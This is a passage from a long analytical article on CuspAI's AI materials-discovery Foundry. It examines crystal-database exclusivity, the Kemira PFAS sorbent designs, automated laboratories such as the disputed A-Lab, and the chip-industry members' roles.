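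Crystallographers seem to have said little about the deal in public. The June review came too early to discuss it, but gives both sides of the wider question of openness. It describes the CSD as a pioneer of well-organised, easy-to-find data that is not open. It also defends some secrecy, especially while a company is waiting to file a patent, and endorses the principle "as open as possible and as closed as necessary." That principle would support delaying the release of a new structure, but it's harder to use it to defend exclusive rights over structures that researchers published decades ago.

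Academics may have more freedom than CCDC's terms imply. Under the European Union's 2019 copyright directive, research organisations can mine databases to which they have lawful access, and a contract can't take that right away. How far this covers training a model is still disputed, and English law, which governs CCDC's terms, has a narrower exception. CCDC has also released a collection of metal-organic frameworks that anyone may use for non-commercial research under a Creative Commons licence. Such licences are irrevocable, so CuspAI's exclusivity can't stop a university from training on copies it already has.

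### Open alternatives

A company that can't train on the CSD or ICSD still has other data. The sizes in this table are approximate.

| Database | Contents | Size | Use for training AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSD | Measured organic and metal-organic crystals | 1.4 million | Requires CCDC's written agreement; CuspAI claims exclusive rights |
| ICSD | Measured inorganic crystals | 300,000 | CuspAI claims exclusive rights |
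| Crystallography Open Database | Measured crystals of all these kinds | 500,000 | Free |
| Materials Project | Inorganic crystals with properties calculated by DFT | 200,000 | Free, with restrictions on some data |

The Crystallography Open Database is the closest substitute for the CSD and ICSD. Volunteers and academics run it, and anyone can download all of it. It covers at most about 30% of the other two databases' combined entries. It also has fewer staff to correct and standardise entries, so a company that used it would have to clean more of the data itself.

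The Materials Project, led by CuspAI's adviser Kristin Persson, includes properties that the crystal databases mostly lack, such as a band gap for most of its crystals. These band gaps are calculated with DFT, which usually underestimates them, so a company looking for a band gap of 3.0 eV would have to correct for this. Many of the project's starting structures came from the ICSD, and the recalculated versions are already public, so CuspAI's exclusive rights cannot keep those from its competitors.

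The Materials Project generally excludes crystals in which two elements share positions at random, because a standard DFT calculation needs one definite element at each position. The ICSD includes many of these crystals, and training on them could help MIRA avoid the mistake that Microsoft's team apparently made with its tantalum chromium oxide, if CuspAI's models can represent disorder. The CSD is harder to replace than the ICSD, because no open collection of measured organic crystals comes close to its size.

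### Whether data quality decides almost everything

CuspAI says in its announcement that the quality of an AI system for materials discovery is "determined almost entirely" by the quality of its training data. Some of the evidence from Meta's work supports this, since leaving the suspect frameworks out of the OpenDAC training data improved predictions of gas uptake. Training on nitrogen data also improved predictions for nitrogen, but that result shows the importance of coverage rather than quality, because even a flawless database wouldn't have helped if it covered the wrong materials.

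Other results show that model design matters a great deal. UMA-L's shortcut for predicting forces made it much worse than UMA-M on crystal vibrations, although both were trained on largely the same data. AlphaFold is a clearer example. Between 2018 and 2020, its typical score on the hardest proteins in an international contest rose from about 60 to 87 out of 100. The Protein Data Bank grew only modestly in that time, and most of the improvement came from a new network design.

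The CSD and ICSD together have about 3.4 times as many structures as the Crystallography Open Database. In many machine-learning systems, the error falls in proportion to *n*^(−*a*), where *n* is the number of training examples and *a* depends on the task. As a rough estimate, CuspAI's extra data would therefore cut the error by about 12% if *a* is 0.1, 26% if it is 0.25, and 46% if it is 0.5. These figures assume that the extra structures are as varied and relevant as the others, and they ignore differences in curation. An advantage of this size would be well worth paying for, but a competitor with a better model could overcome it.

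CuspAI could test its claim directly by training the same model twice, once on open data alone and once with the CSD and ICSD added, and having a laboratory try to make a sample of the materials each one proposes. It could publish the two success rates without revealing the data, but has not published such a comparison.

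## Kemira: the search for materials that remove PFAS from water

CuspAI cites one completed project as its track record, a six-month search with the Finnish chemicals company Kemira for materials that remove PFAS from water. The search produced about 20 designs, but the two companies' announcements don't include laboratory measurements for any of them.

### Why PFAS are hard to remove

PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances) are synthetic chemicals with fluorine atoms attached to a chain of carbon atoms. Manufacturers have used them in non-stick pans, waterproof jackets and firefighting foam, and chipmakers use them too. The carbon-fluorine bond is the strongest in organic chemistry, according to *New ‘hunter-killer’ chemistry captures and destroys forever chemicals*, and sunlight, bacteria and ordinary water treatment rarely break it.

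PFAS are also very dilute. Joshua Moon said in the University of Florida's *New technique filters PFAS forever chemicals using “molecular Velcro”* (2026) that this makes them hard to detect and separate, though they can still affect health. In 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency set a limit of four parts per trillion for PFOS, one of the best-known PFAS. An Olympic swimming pool at that limit would contain about 10 milligrams of PFOS, less than a grain of rice.

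Kemira chose three PFAS as targets. PFOS has eight carbon atoms, and 3M, now a Foundry member, used to make it in large quantities. PFBS has four carbon atoms, and 3M adopted it as a replacement in some products. GenX, another replacement chemical, has six carbon atoms and an oxygen atom in its chain. All three carry a negative charge in water.

### Activated carbon and ion-exchange resins

Water companies usually remove PFAS with activated carbon or ion-exchange resins, according to *Non-conventional sorption materials for the removal of legacy and emerging PFAS* (Calore et al., 2024). Both are sorbents, materials that hold on to PFAS as the water flows past.

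Activated carbon is charcoal with so many tiny pores that one gram has a surface of roughly 1,000 square metres. The fluorinated tail of a PFAS molecule disrupts the bonds between water molecules, so the energy falls when the tail leaves the water and settles on the carbon. This drop is large for a long tail like that of PFOS. It is much smaller for PFBS, which has half as many carbon atoms, so PFBS passes through the filter sooner. Organic matter from soil and plants also fills the pores. Molecules that arrive later and bind more strongly can push PFBS off the carbon, and for a while the water leaving the filter may contain more PFBS than the water going in.

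Ion-exchange resins are plastic beads with fixed positive charges. Each charge initially holds a negative ion, usually chloride, which a PFAS ion can replace. The resins work better than carbon for many short-chain PFAS, but the plastic also binds long tails more strongly than short ones, and other negative ions compete for the same sites. In water with 10 parts per trillion of PFOS and a fairly ordinary 20 milligrams of chloride per litre, there are about 28 million chloride ions for every PFOS ion. Cleaning a resin for reuse often takes a solvent such as methanol as well as salt, so many operators burn or bury the resin after one use.

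### What a better material must do

Calore et al. list selectivity, capacity and faster uptake among the aims of research on new sorbents. At trace concentrations, capacity can be a misleading measure. A common formula for the amount of PFAS that a sorbent holds is

*q* = *q*ₘ*KC* / (1 + *KC*)

where *q*ₘ is the amount it holds when full, *C* is the concentration in the water and *K* measures how strongly it binds PFAS. When *C* is tiny, *q* is almost exactly *q*ₘ*KC*. A material with a tenth of the capacity but a hundred times the binding strength would therefore hold ten times as much.

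The product *q*ₘ*K* is the distribution coefficient, *K*d. If a litre of filter contains *ρ* kilograms of sorbent, it can hold *ρK*d*C* of PFAS. Each litre of water brings in *C*, so the filter can treat about *ρK*d litres, or **bed volumes**, before PFAS starts to come through. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *ρ* is 0.5 and *K*d is 100,000 litres per kilogram for PFOS but only 10,000 for PFBS. If one bed volume passes every ten minutes, the filter will stop PFOS for about eleven months and PFBS for about five weeks.

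CuspAI designed metal-organic frameworks (MOFs) for Kemira. In many MOFs, water breaks the bonds between the metal and the organic molecules, which destroys the pores and may release metal into the drinking water. Most MOFs are also fine powders that would clog a filter, so a manufacturer has to form them into beads without blocking the pores.

MOFs could be harder to regenerate than carbon. Operators reactivate used carbon in a furnace, typically at more than 800°C, which also destroys much of the PFAS. Most MOFs would break down at that temperature. Operators could rinse them with a liquid instead, but the PFAS in the liquid would then have to be destroyed.

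MOFs also tend to cost far more than activated carbon. If a MOF cost 20 times as much per litre of filter and treated ten times as much water per use, it would have to be regenerated and reused at least once to match the carbon's purchase price per litre of water treated.

### From the alliance to the 20 candidates

Kemira's water business mainly sells coagulants, which make dirt clump together, and polymers. It wants to expand into removing PFAS and drug residues, and is building a plant in Helsingborg, Sweden, to reactivate used carbon. In Kemira's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), chief executive Antti Salminen said that activated carbon was the main method, but that Kemira also needed more specific technologies. He said the project with CuspAI had started in June 2025.

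The companies announced their alliance on 9 July. Business Weekly's *CuspAI and Kemira join forces in AI-driven materials innovation* (2025) reported that the alliance would first focus on "in silico" development, which means developing molecules and formulations digitally (Water Online, 2025). In October, Salminen told investors that the project was "progressing very well".

Kemira announced the result on 21 May 2026 in *New AI-Designed Materials Show Promising Potential to Remove "Forever Chemicals"* (2026). CuspAI had delivered more than 5,000 MOF designs, with "full property data" for the three PFAS, and the partners had narrowed them to about 20. Kemira said this took six months, but the announcement came eleven months after the start date that Salminen gave. Kemira hasn't given dates for the design work, which may have ended around December 2025 or begun later than June 2025.

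Kemira's target of one part per billion was loose. It is 250 times the American limit for PFOS, so a material could meet the target and still leave the water far above the limit. Kemira hasn't said what concentration the designs should achieve in the treated water.

The release also mentions new functional groups, the small clusters of atoms that give a molecule much of its chemical behaviour. These could be more useful than the MOFs, because if one binds PFBS well, Kemira might be able to attach it to a plastic bead and avoid most of the problems with stability and price. Kemira didn't identify the groups but said they had potential for "broader adsorption products".

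According to the release, CuspAI's seed and Series A rounds raised over $200 million, not $130 million, which explains most of the gap in its fundraising total.

### What 300 trillion means

The 20 candidates are one in 15 trillion of the possible structures, but 300 trillion is the size of the search space, not the number of structures that anyone simulated. Simulating them all in six months would have required getting through about 19 million structures per second. At the speed of UMA's small version, with 200 steps for each 1,000-atom structure, that would have taken about 160 million Nvidia H100 chips.

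The figure of 300 trillion seems to describe MOFs in general, because Kemira wrote that the number of possible MOFs runs to hundreds of trillions and CuspAI gave the same 300 trillion for its carbon-capture project. A space of this size is easy to define. For example, 1,000 framework shapes, 300 metal clusters and a billion organic molecules to link them would give 300 trillion combinations. Adding more molecules would make the space larger without any further work on PFAS.

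Some coverage blurred this distinction. WaterWorld's *Kemira and CuspAI use generative AI to develop new PFAS removal materials* reported that the project "evaluated" roughly 300 trillion structures. Kemira's release encouraged that reading by claiming that a "record amount of structures was evaluated", without giving the number.

The 5,000 designs are a better measure of the work, and choosing 20 of them means keeping one in 250. CuspAI must have generated more than 5,000, but probably not trillions. When it generated MOFs for OpenDAC, about 4,000 of 53,000 passed the basic checks. At that rate, 5,000 usable designs would have taken about 66,000 attempts.

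### Whether anyone has made them

CuspAI's launch announcement, in North American Clean Energy, describes "twenty validated novel candidates for further testing and validation". Most likely, CuspAI had validated them by calculation and the laboratory work was still to come. Kemira's release calls them "potential material designs", not validated ones, and doesn't mention a synthesis or a measurement. Coyne, whose firm has invested in CuspAI, wrote of "candidate designs now advancing into development", which also suggests they existed only on a computer.

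Kemira's *January-June 2026 Half-Year Financial Report* (2026), published three days before the Foundry's launch, says that the project "is now advancing to a development and testing phase". The report gives no performance figures, and neither company has named the laboratory that will make the samples. Kemira could do some of the testing at its research centre in Espoo, Finland, or use the Foundry's laboratories.

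The companies' announcements don't cite a paper or a patent. Kemira or CuspAI may still have applied for a patent, because patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after the first filing. An application first filed in December 2025 would become public in about June 2027.

The calculations may be less reliable for PFAS than for carbon capture. A gas molecule enters a pore from nearly empty space, but a PFAS molecule has to leave the water around it and push other water out of the pore, so the result depends on a small difference between large energies. As with carbon dioxide, an error of 5 kilojoules per mole throws the prediction off by a factor of about 7.5, so a filter that lasts five weeks could appear to last almost nine months.

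CuspAI hasn't said which model it used. If it used UMA, the model's original training data for MOFs didn't include PFAS, and a simulation of PFBS inside a MOF would need a positive ion to balance the charge.

Having 20 candidates helps because only one has to work. If each had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one success would be 88%; at 1% each, it would be 18%. But the candidates came from the same software, so they probably share some of its errors and could all fail for the same reason.

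### The years saved

CuspAI says the process "previously took the customer years", but it doesn't identify an earlier Kemira project for comparison. Kemira mainly sells coagulants and polymers, so it may never have run a similar search for MOFs.

The partners were already making this comparison in July 2025, when the project had barely begun. Business Weekly reported them as saying that AI could cut materials discovery from "up to a decade" to "as little as six months". Kemira's *Annual Report 2025* similarly described the partnership as "accelerating discovery from years to months". The project may well have met its deadline, but nobody seems to have measured how long the same work would have taken without CuspAI.

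A decade usually includes making and testing materials, while the six months apparently covered only design. Linköping University's *Tailor-made thin materials to remove PFAS from water* (2026) describes a project by the Swedish researcher Johanna Rosén, who has 32 million kronor over five years and will also use AI to look for materials that remove PFAS. The project's length suggests that AI hasn't cut the whole job to months, though it is only a rough guide because grants often last five years whatever the subject. It would be fairer to compare CuspAI's speed with how long another computational group would need to produce 20 designs of the same quality.

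### What would show that it worked

Kemira has said little about the project since July. In October, BusinessGreen's *How Kemira is harnessing AI to help remove 'forever chemicals'* (2026) repeated the figure of 300 trillion structures in its introduction to an interview with Kemira's research head, Sampo Lahtinen.

Rivals already have materials to test. The University of Florida's chemical engineers have made a reusable gel that, by their account, filters PFAS more efficiently than many widely used commercial products. Kemira's candidates would have to beat materials like this as well as carbon, and these results would show whether they do:

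| Test | Result that would count |
|---|---|
| X-ray pattern of a sample | It matches the design, and the pores are open |
| Uptake from pure water at trace levels | *K*d for PFBS and GenX is well above that of carbon and resin |
| Uptake from river or tap water | Most of the advantage survives competition from salts and organic matter |
| Several months in water | The crystal keeps its structure and releases almost no metal |
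| Repeated regeneration | The material still works after dozens of cycles, and the operator can destroy the PFAS it releases |
| Small filter column | It treats more bed volumes than carbon or resin in the same water |
| Pilot plant | It runs for about a year on a water company's own supply, at a competitive cost |

The first two tests need no more than about a gram of material, and a good laboratory could finish them within weeks of making a sample. The pilot plant needs many kilograms, and Kemira would be paying for it in a difficult period. The company issued a profit warning in June 2026 and cut more than 130 jobs in the second quarter. Its research spending fell only slightly from a year earlier, to €27.7 million in the first half of the year.

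Demand could also change. In 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency said it intended to keep its limit for PFOS but withdraw those for GenX and PFBS. A replacement for carbon is most needed for GenX and PFBS, so American water companies would have less reason to pay for one. European rules still limit the combined total of 20 PFAS, including PFBS.

A long-lasting filter also takes a long time to test. Engineers can speed up the column test by grinding the sorbent finer and using a smaller column, but a pilot plant has to run at normal speed. Even if Kemira had a working sample by the end of 2026, it probably wouldn't have a full year of pilot data before 2028.

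## A*STAR and the laboratories that make and test candidates

Laboratories will have to make Kemira's 20 designs and anything else that MIRA proposes. The Foundry has 15 laboratories, but CuspAI has announced a specific project with only one of them, A*STAR, Singapore's public research agency.

### The partnership in Singapore

A*STAR and CuspAI have agreed to work together for five years, starting with semiconductors, carbon capture and advanced electronics. They want to add alloys and ceramics for extreme environments later, along with materials that control sound or light. The first project has begun, but they haven't said what material they are looking for or whether a customer is paying for the work. The announcement also mentions "several projects" under way at A*STAR, some of them on batteries. These projects may be A*STAR's work with other companies.

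Neither side has disclosed the partnership's cost, funders, staff numbers or milestones. The only facility A*STAR describes is what it calls Southeast Asia's first fully autonomous MOF laboratory, at its Institute of Materials Research and Engineering (IMRE). It does not list the instruments or say how many samples the laboratory can make.

Making a MOF usually involves dissolving a metal salt and an organic molecule in a solvent, heating the mixture in a sealed container, and waiting hours or days for crystals. A small change in temperature or acidity can produce a different crystal or a shapeless powder, so finding the right conditions means trying many combinations, which is work suited to a robot. Testing every combination of five temperatures, five concentrations and four solvents takes 100 experiments for one design, or 2,000 for Kemira's 20 designs. Neither A*STAR nor Kemira has said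 that A*STAR will make those designs.

CuspAI could use help making its candidates. It managed to make fewer than ten MOFs in its carbon-capture project, according to The Star. Other groups also struggle to make the MOFs they design. MOFGen, the published design system, generated hundreds of thousands of structures, and its developers reported making five. Wu and Jiang (2026) warn in *Interrogating the synthetic likelihood of metal–organic frameworks* that many MOFs designed on computers may never be made in a laboratory.

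Edwards said in A*STAR's announcement that CuspAI's designs for industrial partners could now move into synthesis and testing "within months, not years". This estimate covers only the time until testing can start, not how long a customer would wait for a material that works.

### What the 15 laboratories can do

CuspAI hasn't published a division of labour, so this table groups the laboratories by their usual work. Several would fit in more than one row.

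| Main strength | Laboratories |
|---|---|
| Chips and thin films | ATLANT 3D, imec, Tyndall National Institute |
| Catalysts and energy materials | Avantium, Dutch Institute for Fundamental Energy Research (DIFFER), hte, VSParticle |
| Automated synthesis and testing | A*STAR, Big Chemistry, Cambridge University |
| Broader research and measurement | AMOLF, Eindhoven University of Technology, Henry Royce Institute, Technical University of Denmark, University of Amsterdam |

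**imec**, a Belgian research centre, develops manufacturing processes with the chip industry. It can deposit a candidate as a film on a silicon wafer, etch the film into the shape of a component and measure how well it conducts. A material that looks good as a powder can fail as a film, for example by peeling off or leaking atoms into the silicon. Patrick Vandenameele, imec's chief executive, said on CuspAI's website that imec could contribute "both our experimental infrastructure and our compute know-how". He did not say how much time the Foundry would get on imec's machines.

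Tyndall, in Ireland, also makes and tests chips. In its statement, Michael Nolan welcomes the combination of expertise, talent, data, computing and AI but doesn't specify which of these Tyndall will supply. Nolan leads a group that models materials for devices, so Tyndall may contribute simulations as well as experiments.

**ATLANT 3D**, a Danish company, makes machines for a localized form of atomic-layer deposition. In the ordinary process, a gas spreads over the whole wafer, and its molecules stick to the surface until they cover it. A second gas reacts with that layer and leaves an extremely thin film, and repeating the two steps thickens the film. The company's flyer *Unique Direct Processing Platform Technology* describes a tiny nozzle that delivers the gases only where the user wants them. A researcher can therefore put many different films on one wafer instead of using a wafer for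 each.

ATLANT 3D says its newest research machine can handle more than 450 types of material, according to *ATLANT 3D Scales Atomic-Level Additive Manufacturing for Chips and AI*. Four days before the Foundry's launch, it announced that a large AI company, which it didn't name, had ordered a materials-discovery laboratory. It is planning a shared materials hub in Singapore with IMRE, as PIC Magazine reported in *ATLANT 3D, A*STAR team on AI materials hub*, and has signed a similar memorandum with the National University of Singapore, which isn't a Foundry member. Neither announcement mentions CuspAI, which suggests that some of the Foundry's laboratories would have worked together without it.

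**VSParticle**, a Dutch company, makes porous metal films by spark ablation. An electric spark vaporises a little metal from an electrode, the vapour condenses into particles a few billionths of a metre wide, and a gas stream carries them to a surface, where they form the film. Such films make good catalysts because much of the metal is exposed. The electrodes have to conduct electricity, so the method can't be used to make MOFs.

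In a project with Meta and the University of Toronto, VSParticle made 525 materials in "only a few months" (VSParticle, 2024). Meta supplied the predictions and Toronto tested the films, much as the Foundry intends to divide its work. VSParticle estimated that AI models would need 10,000 to 100,000 tested materials to work properly. If the first 525 took four months, 10,000 would take more than six years at the same speed. The company was developing a printer with about 67 times as many sparks per second, though that would help only if the testing kept up.

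**hte**, a German company, tests catalysts in rows of small reactors. Each reactor holds a different catalyst, the same gas flows through all of them, and instruments measure what comes out. Chemists can leave the reactors running for weeks to see which catalysts wear out. The launch announcement gives hte's full name, "the high throughput experimentation company", but does not describe its role.

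The **Henry Royce Institute**, Britain's national institute for advanced materials, is a network whose founding partners include Cambridge, which the Foundry lists separately. Institute staff promised expertise, facilities and networks, and linked that promise to the institute's Materials 4.0 Framework, a plan for using AI, data and automation from discovery to manufacturing. Among the most useful facilities for the Foundry would be electron microscopes, which can show columns of atoms in a thin slice of crystal and can sometimes answer questions that X-rays leave unresolved.

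Shijing Sun's team at the University of Cambridge is developing robots that make, measure and test materials, according to the university. Sun was part of an earlier group (Chong, Alsabia and colleagues, 2025) that used a robot and image recognition to speed up the growth and analysis of Co-MOF-74, a framework that chemists already knew how to make. Starting with a known material was sensible because the group could check the robot's results.

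Shimadzu makes instruments for this kind of analysis, but it joined as an industrial partner, and nobody has said whether the laboratories will use its equipment.

### Regional hubs and the missing American laboratory

Fourteen of the 15 laboratories have their headquarters in Europe, and the other is A*STAR. None is American, although CuspAI plans a regional hub in the United States.

Edwards told Bloomberg, whose report The Star republished, that much of the $450 million CuspAI raised in July would go to laboratories "with foundry partners" in Cambridge, Singapore and the San Francisco Bay Area. This could mean building its own laboratories, sharing them with members, or paying members to expand theirs. The money could support IMRE in Singapore and Sun's team in Cambridge, but the list has no obvious candidate in the Bay Area. CuspAI hasn't said who would own the three laboratories, what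 they would contain or when they would open. TNW reported that CuspAI was also adding staff in Amsterdam, Berlin and Tokyo, but Edwards didn't mention laboratories there.

In the launch announcement, CuspAI contrasted its network with "the physical constraints of a single, isolated laboratory". Spending heavily on three sites is consistent with that if they do a different job from the rest of the network.

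Chemists rarely make a new material on the first attempt, and each attempt depends on the result of the last one. Suppose an attempt takes two days, and sending the sample elsewhere for analysis adds ten days of packing, shipping and queueing. Six attempts would take 12 days at one site and 72 days across two. A finished sample needs to travel only once, to a specialist such as imec or hte, so the delay matters much less. The sensible arrangement would be to make the repeated attempts in one place and use the network for the specialised tests. The shipping delay would also limit the benefit of having MIRA assign each job to a different laboratory.

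### How an automated laboratory makes a powder

CuspAI's laboratories have published little about how they would work together, but *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes in detail a complete automated cycle at the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. CuspAI's adviser Kristin Persson is a co-author.

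The team started with compounds in the Materials Project that existed only as calculations and looked stable or very nearly so. It excluded radioactive, toxic and very rare elements, removed compositions that appeared in a handbook or a large set of published recipes, and kept only those that should survive in air. That left 146 compounds, and the team chose 57 with readily available ingredients.

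For each target, software searched 33,343 published recipes for the most similar known compound and copied its ingredients, much as a chemist would. It proposed up to five recipes this way. A second model estimated a temperature for each, and the team used the average for all of them so that the samples could share a furnace.

One robot then weighed out the powders and mixed them for nine minutes with ethanol and small ceramic balls. Another put the dried mixture in a furnace, which held it at the chosen temperature for four hours. After the product cooled, a machine ground it and a robot arm placed it in an X-ray instrument for eight minutes.

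X-rays reflect strongly from a crystal only at certain angles, which satisfy

*λ* = 2*d* sin *θ*

where *λ* is the wavelength, *d* is the distance between layers of atoms and *θ* is the angle between the beam and the layers. A powder contains a huge number of tiny crystals facing every direction, so some are always at the right angle for each spacing. The result is a pattern of peaks that works rather like a fingerprint. If the powder is a mixture, the patterns lie on top of each other.

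The A-Lab used a neural network to identify the compounds in each mixture. The team trained it on 200 simulated patterns for each known compound that might be present, with realistic flaws such as strained crystals and impurities. Most of the structures used to simulate the patterns came from the ICSD, so CuspAI's claimed exclusive rights to train on it could matter to anyone building a similar system. A second program then checked the answer by **Rietveld refinement**, which fits a model of the crystals to the whole powder pattern.

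The A-Lab counted a synthesis as a success if the target made up more than half of the product. Otherwise, it repeated the recipe at a temperature 300°C lower to identify what had formed along the way. Powders tend to react two at a time, so the software kept a list of which pairs react and what they make, and could then skip recipes that would fail in the same way. In one case, the first recipe formed two very stable phosphates, which left only 8 meV per atom of energy to drive the last reaction. A different route left 77 meV per atom, and the yield rose by about 70%.

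In 17 days the A-Lab tested 353 recipes, about 21 a day. By the corrected count it made 36 of the 57 targets, or 63%, although only 30% of the recipes worked. Thirty of the 36 came from recipes based on the literature, and the other six came from the software's second attempts. If each recipe had an independent 30% chance of working, six attempts per target would have made about 88% of the targets. The actual share was lower because some targets failed with every recipe. Most of those reacted too slowly, and the team later made two of them by regrinding the powder by hand and heating it to a higher temperature, which the A-Lab couldn't do by itself.

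### The dispute over the A-Lab's compounds

The original version had a bolder title, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. It reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets, or 43 with some human help.

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), chemists at Princeton and University College London, examined all 43 of the A-Lab's products and concluded that none was new. By their account, the A-Lab had misidentified most of them, and the few it had identified correctly were already known. They praised the robots and the choice of recipes, and mainly blamed the automated refinement and the way computers represent crystals.

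They thought two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds with compositional disorder, the same problem that Juelsholt later found in Microsoft's tantalum chromium oxide. The Materials Project leaves out such disorder, so a version of a known compound with each metal in its own positions can look like a new material, even though a furnace may only produce the disordered version.

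X-rays can sometimes tell the two apart. Suppose two metals alternate from layer to layer in a simplified crystal with layers 3 ångströms apart. The pattern then repeats every 6 ångströms instead of every 3. With a common X-ray wavelength of 1.54 ångströms, both versions produce a peak about 30° from the beam's original direction, but only the ordered one produces another at about 15°.

The strength of that extra peak depends on how differently the two metals scatter X-rays, which depends mostly on how many electrons each has. Iron has 26 and manganese 25, so the extra peak would be roughly ((26 + 25)/(26 − 25))², or 2,600, times weaker than the main one, and the instrument would probably not detect it. A good fit to the ordered structure would then be very weak evidence of ordering, because the disordered structure would fit just as well.

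Leeman and colleagues argued that a chemist who claims a new material has to rule out known ones. The chemist should try to explain the sample's X-ray pattern with every known compound that could plausibly have formed, as well as leftover ingredients, and should prefer the simpler explanation if it fits equally well. They also wanted measurements of the sample's chemical composition, which X-ray patterns don't show directly.

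The A-Lab's team answered in January 2026, more than two years after the paper appeared. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) wrote that they had meant the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and reanalysed the other 40 by hand, confirming 36 and finding the remaining four inconclusive. Reviewers checked the new analysis.

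The explanation about novelty is hard to accept because few readers would take "novel materials" in a title to mean materials new to a computer. The corrected paper acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets. It also counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, which is reasonable when testing whether a robot can make a requested material, but not when searching for new compounds.

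The two sides still disagree about identification. The A-Lab's team says that in all 36 cases only a model that includes the target fits the data satisfactorily, whereas its critics thought most of the original identifications were wrong. The team's reanalysis deserves considerable weight because it was manual and reviewers examined it. But the team also says that many samples contained prominent by-products, so a target described as "made" was often part of a mixture rather than a pure sample that could be tested. The A-Lab showed that a robot can choose recipes, carry them out and sometimes improve them, but not that it could discover 41 materials in 17 days.

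A 2026 review, *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, still credits the A-Lab with the old figure of 41 new compounds.

### What automated laboratories have done since

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) avoided much of this argument by aiming for a useful property, whose value hardly depends on whether anyone has made a similar mixture before. Their system, CRESt, tried more than 900 combinations of ingredients over three months and ran 3,500 electrochemical tests. According to MIT News' *AI system learns from many types of scientific information and runs experiments*, CRESt found an eight-element catalyst that delivered 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. A working fuel cell made with the catalyst set a record for its type while using a quarter of the precious metal in earlier devices.

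CRESt still needed a lot of human help, and people did most of the debugging. Early experiments were hard to reproduce, so the team added cameras that could detect a misplaced pipette or a sample whose shape was off by a millimetre.

A system called AIRES searched for new crystals in a family of MOFs that resemble zeolites. It grew crystals automatically, used image recognition, and examined them by single-crystal X-ray diffraction. Single-crystal diffraction gives much more information than a powder pattern because the peaks don't overlap, so a crystal's identity is less open to dispute. *Algorithmic iterative reticular synthesis of zeolitic imidazolate framework crystals* (2025) reports twice as many discoveries as expected from a random search with the same number of attempts, and crystals from ten organic molecules that nobody had used in this family before. The method needs crystals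 large enough to measure individually, which many powders don't contain.

Software for reading powder diffraction patterns has also improved. Some of the A-Lab's researchers have since developed a program that compares several possible explanations of each pattern, which is close to what their critics asked for.

Choosing a material that a laboratory can make remains difficult. *Material Discovery Bench*, a 2026 benchmark from the start-up Discovered Materials, tested seven language models on finding heat-conducting insulators for chips. Calculations indicated that the models found between 1.3 and 4.0 new materials per run. Only one of the materials had a plausible synthesis route, and the start-up was still trying to make the materials in its own laboratory. Developers have since released stronger models, so these results may already understate what AI can do.

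### What the Foundry would need to report

CuspAI has called Kemira's 20 designs "validated" before announcing any laboratory measurements, so it could easily end up in a similar argument. It could avoid most of that argument by saying what it means by "new". A material might be new to MIRA, absent from the ICSD, or absent from the whole scientific literature, even as a disordered version or a slightly different mixture. CuspAI can check this better than most because it has crystal databases and a large collection of journal articles.

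For each material it claims, the Foundry should publish the raw X-ray pattern, the best fit using only known compounds, and a measurement of the composition. If the sample is a mixture, the Foundry should measure the composition of individual grains, since an average over the whole powder could match the target by accident. It should also state how pure the sample was. A purity threshold of 50% is enough to guide a robot's next attempt, but a customer who wants to know a material's band gap or how much PFAS it absorbs needs a much purer sample.

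Failures matter as much as successes, because ten new materials from 12 designs is a much higher success rate than ten from 500. CuspAI should report how many designs it sends to laboratories, how many recipes were tried, and how often a person had to step in. It could publish these totals without revealing any formulas, so members' need for secrecy is not a good reason to withhold them.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to publishing the X-ray patterns, because a competitor could use them to identify the material. But unlike the A-Lab, the network has members who could check each other's results in confidence. A*STAR could make a material and send the recipe to Cambridge, where another team would try to reproduce it and identify the product without knowing what A*STAR had found. Both could sign confidentiality agreements, and CuspAI could publish how often their results matched. If CuspAI paid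 for this check on even ten materials, outsiders would learn more about MIRA than they can from the size of its search space, which is 300 trillion structures.

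## Samsung, Applied Materials and the chip industry

A new chip material has to work with dozens of others on the same wafer, so making a pure, correctly identified sample is only the first step. Fifteen Foundry members besides Nvidia work in chips or displays. Eight of them have statements on CuspAI's website, but none says which material it is looking for.

### From chip designers to chemical suppliers

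AMD designs processors but has most of them made by TSMC, a Taiwanese company that isn't a member. AMD could tell CuspAI where its chips overheat or lose speed, but it couldn't put a new material into them without TSMC. AMD has not said why it joined, though its venture arm owns shares in CuspAI.

Kioxia, a Japanese maker of flash memory, runs its own plants. Its chips store data in cells stacked hundreds of layers high, and some of the materials have to coat the walls of very deep, narrow holes. Its chief technology officer, Hideshi Miyajima, said on CuspAI's website that he hoped for "new possibilities in semiconductor memory materials", which is vague but more specific than what most of the others said.

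VisionPower, a joint venture between Taiwan's Vanguard and the Dutch company NXP, is building a plant in Singapore to make chips with features of 40 to 130 nanometres (nm), mostly for cars, phones and industrial equipment. It hasn't said which materials it wants, but they probably differ from those a maker of advanced processors would want, because its chips don't need the narrowest wires.

Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron make machines that deposit thin films on wafers and etch them into patterns. They can help work out how to deposit a new material, which has to be done before a chipmaker can use it. Yu Cao of Applied Materials wants to combine CuspAI's AI with his company's knowledge of these processes to shorten the path "from concept to viable new materials". David Fried of Lam Research also offers "deep process expertise", but neither he nor Cao mentions staff, machines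 or money.

Sumie Segawa of Tokyo Electron said the Foundry "could disrupt the current business model in the industry", but she didn't explain how. At present, chemical suppliers usually propose materials, equipment makers develop ways to deposit them, and chipmakers choose among them. If a chipmaker could order a material directly from MIRA, the suppliers would lose some of their influence, and an equipment maker would want to know about that change early.

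ASMPT makes machines for packaging, the stage where finished chips are connected to each other and to circuit boards. Hitachi High-Tech makes etching machines and the electron microscopes that measure features on a wafer. Neither company has a statement on the website.

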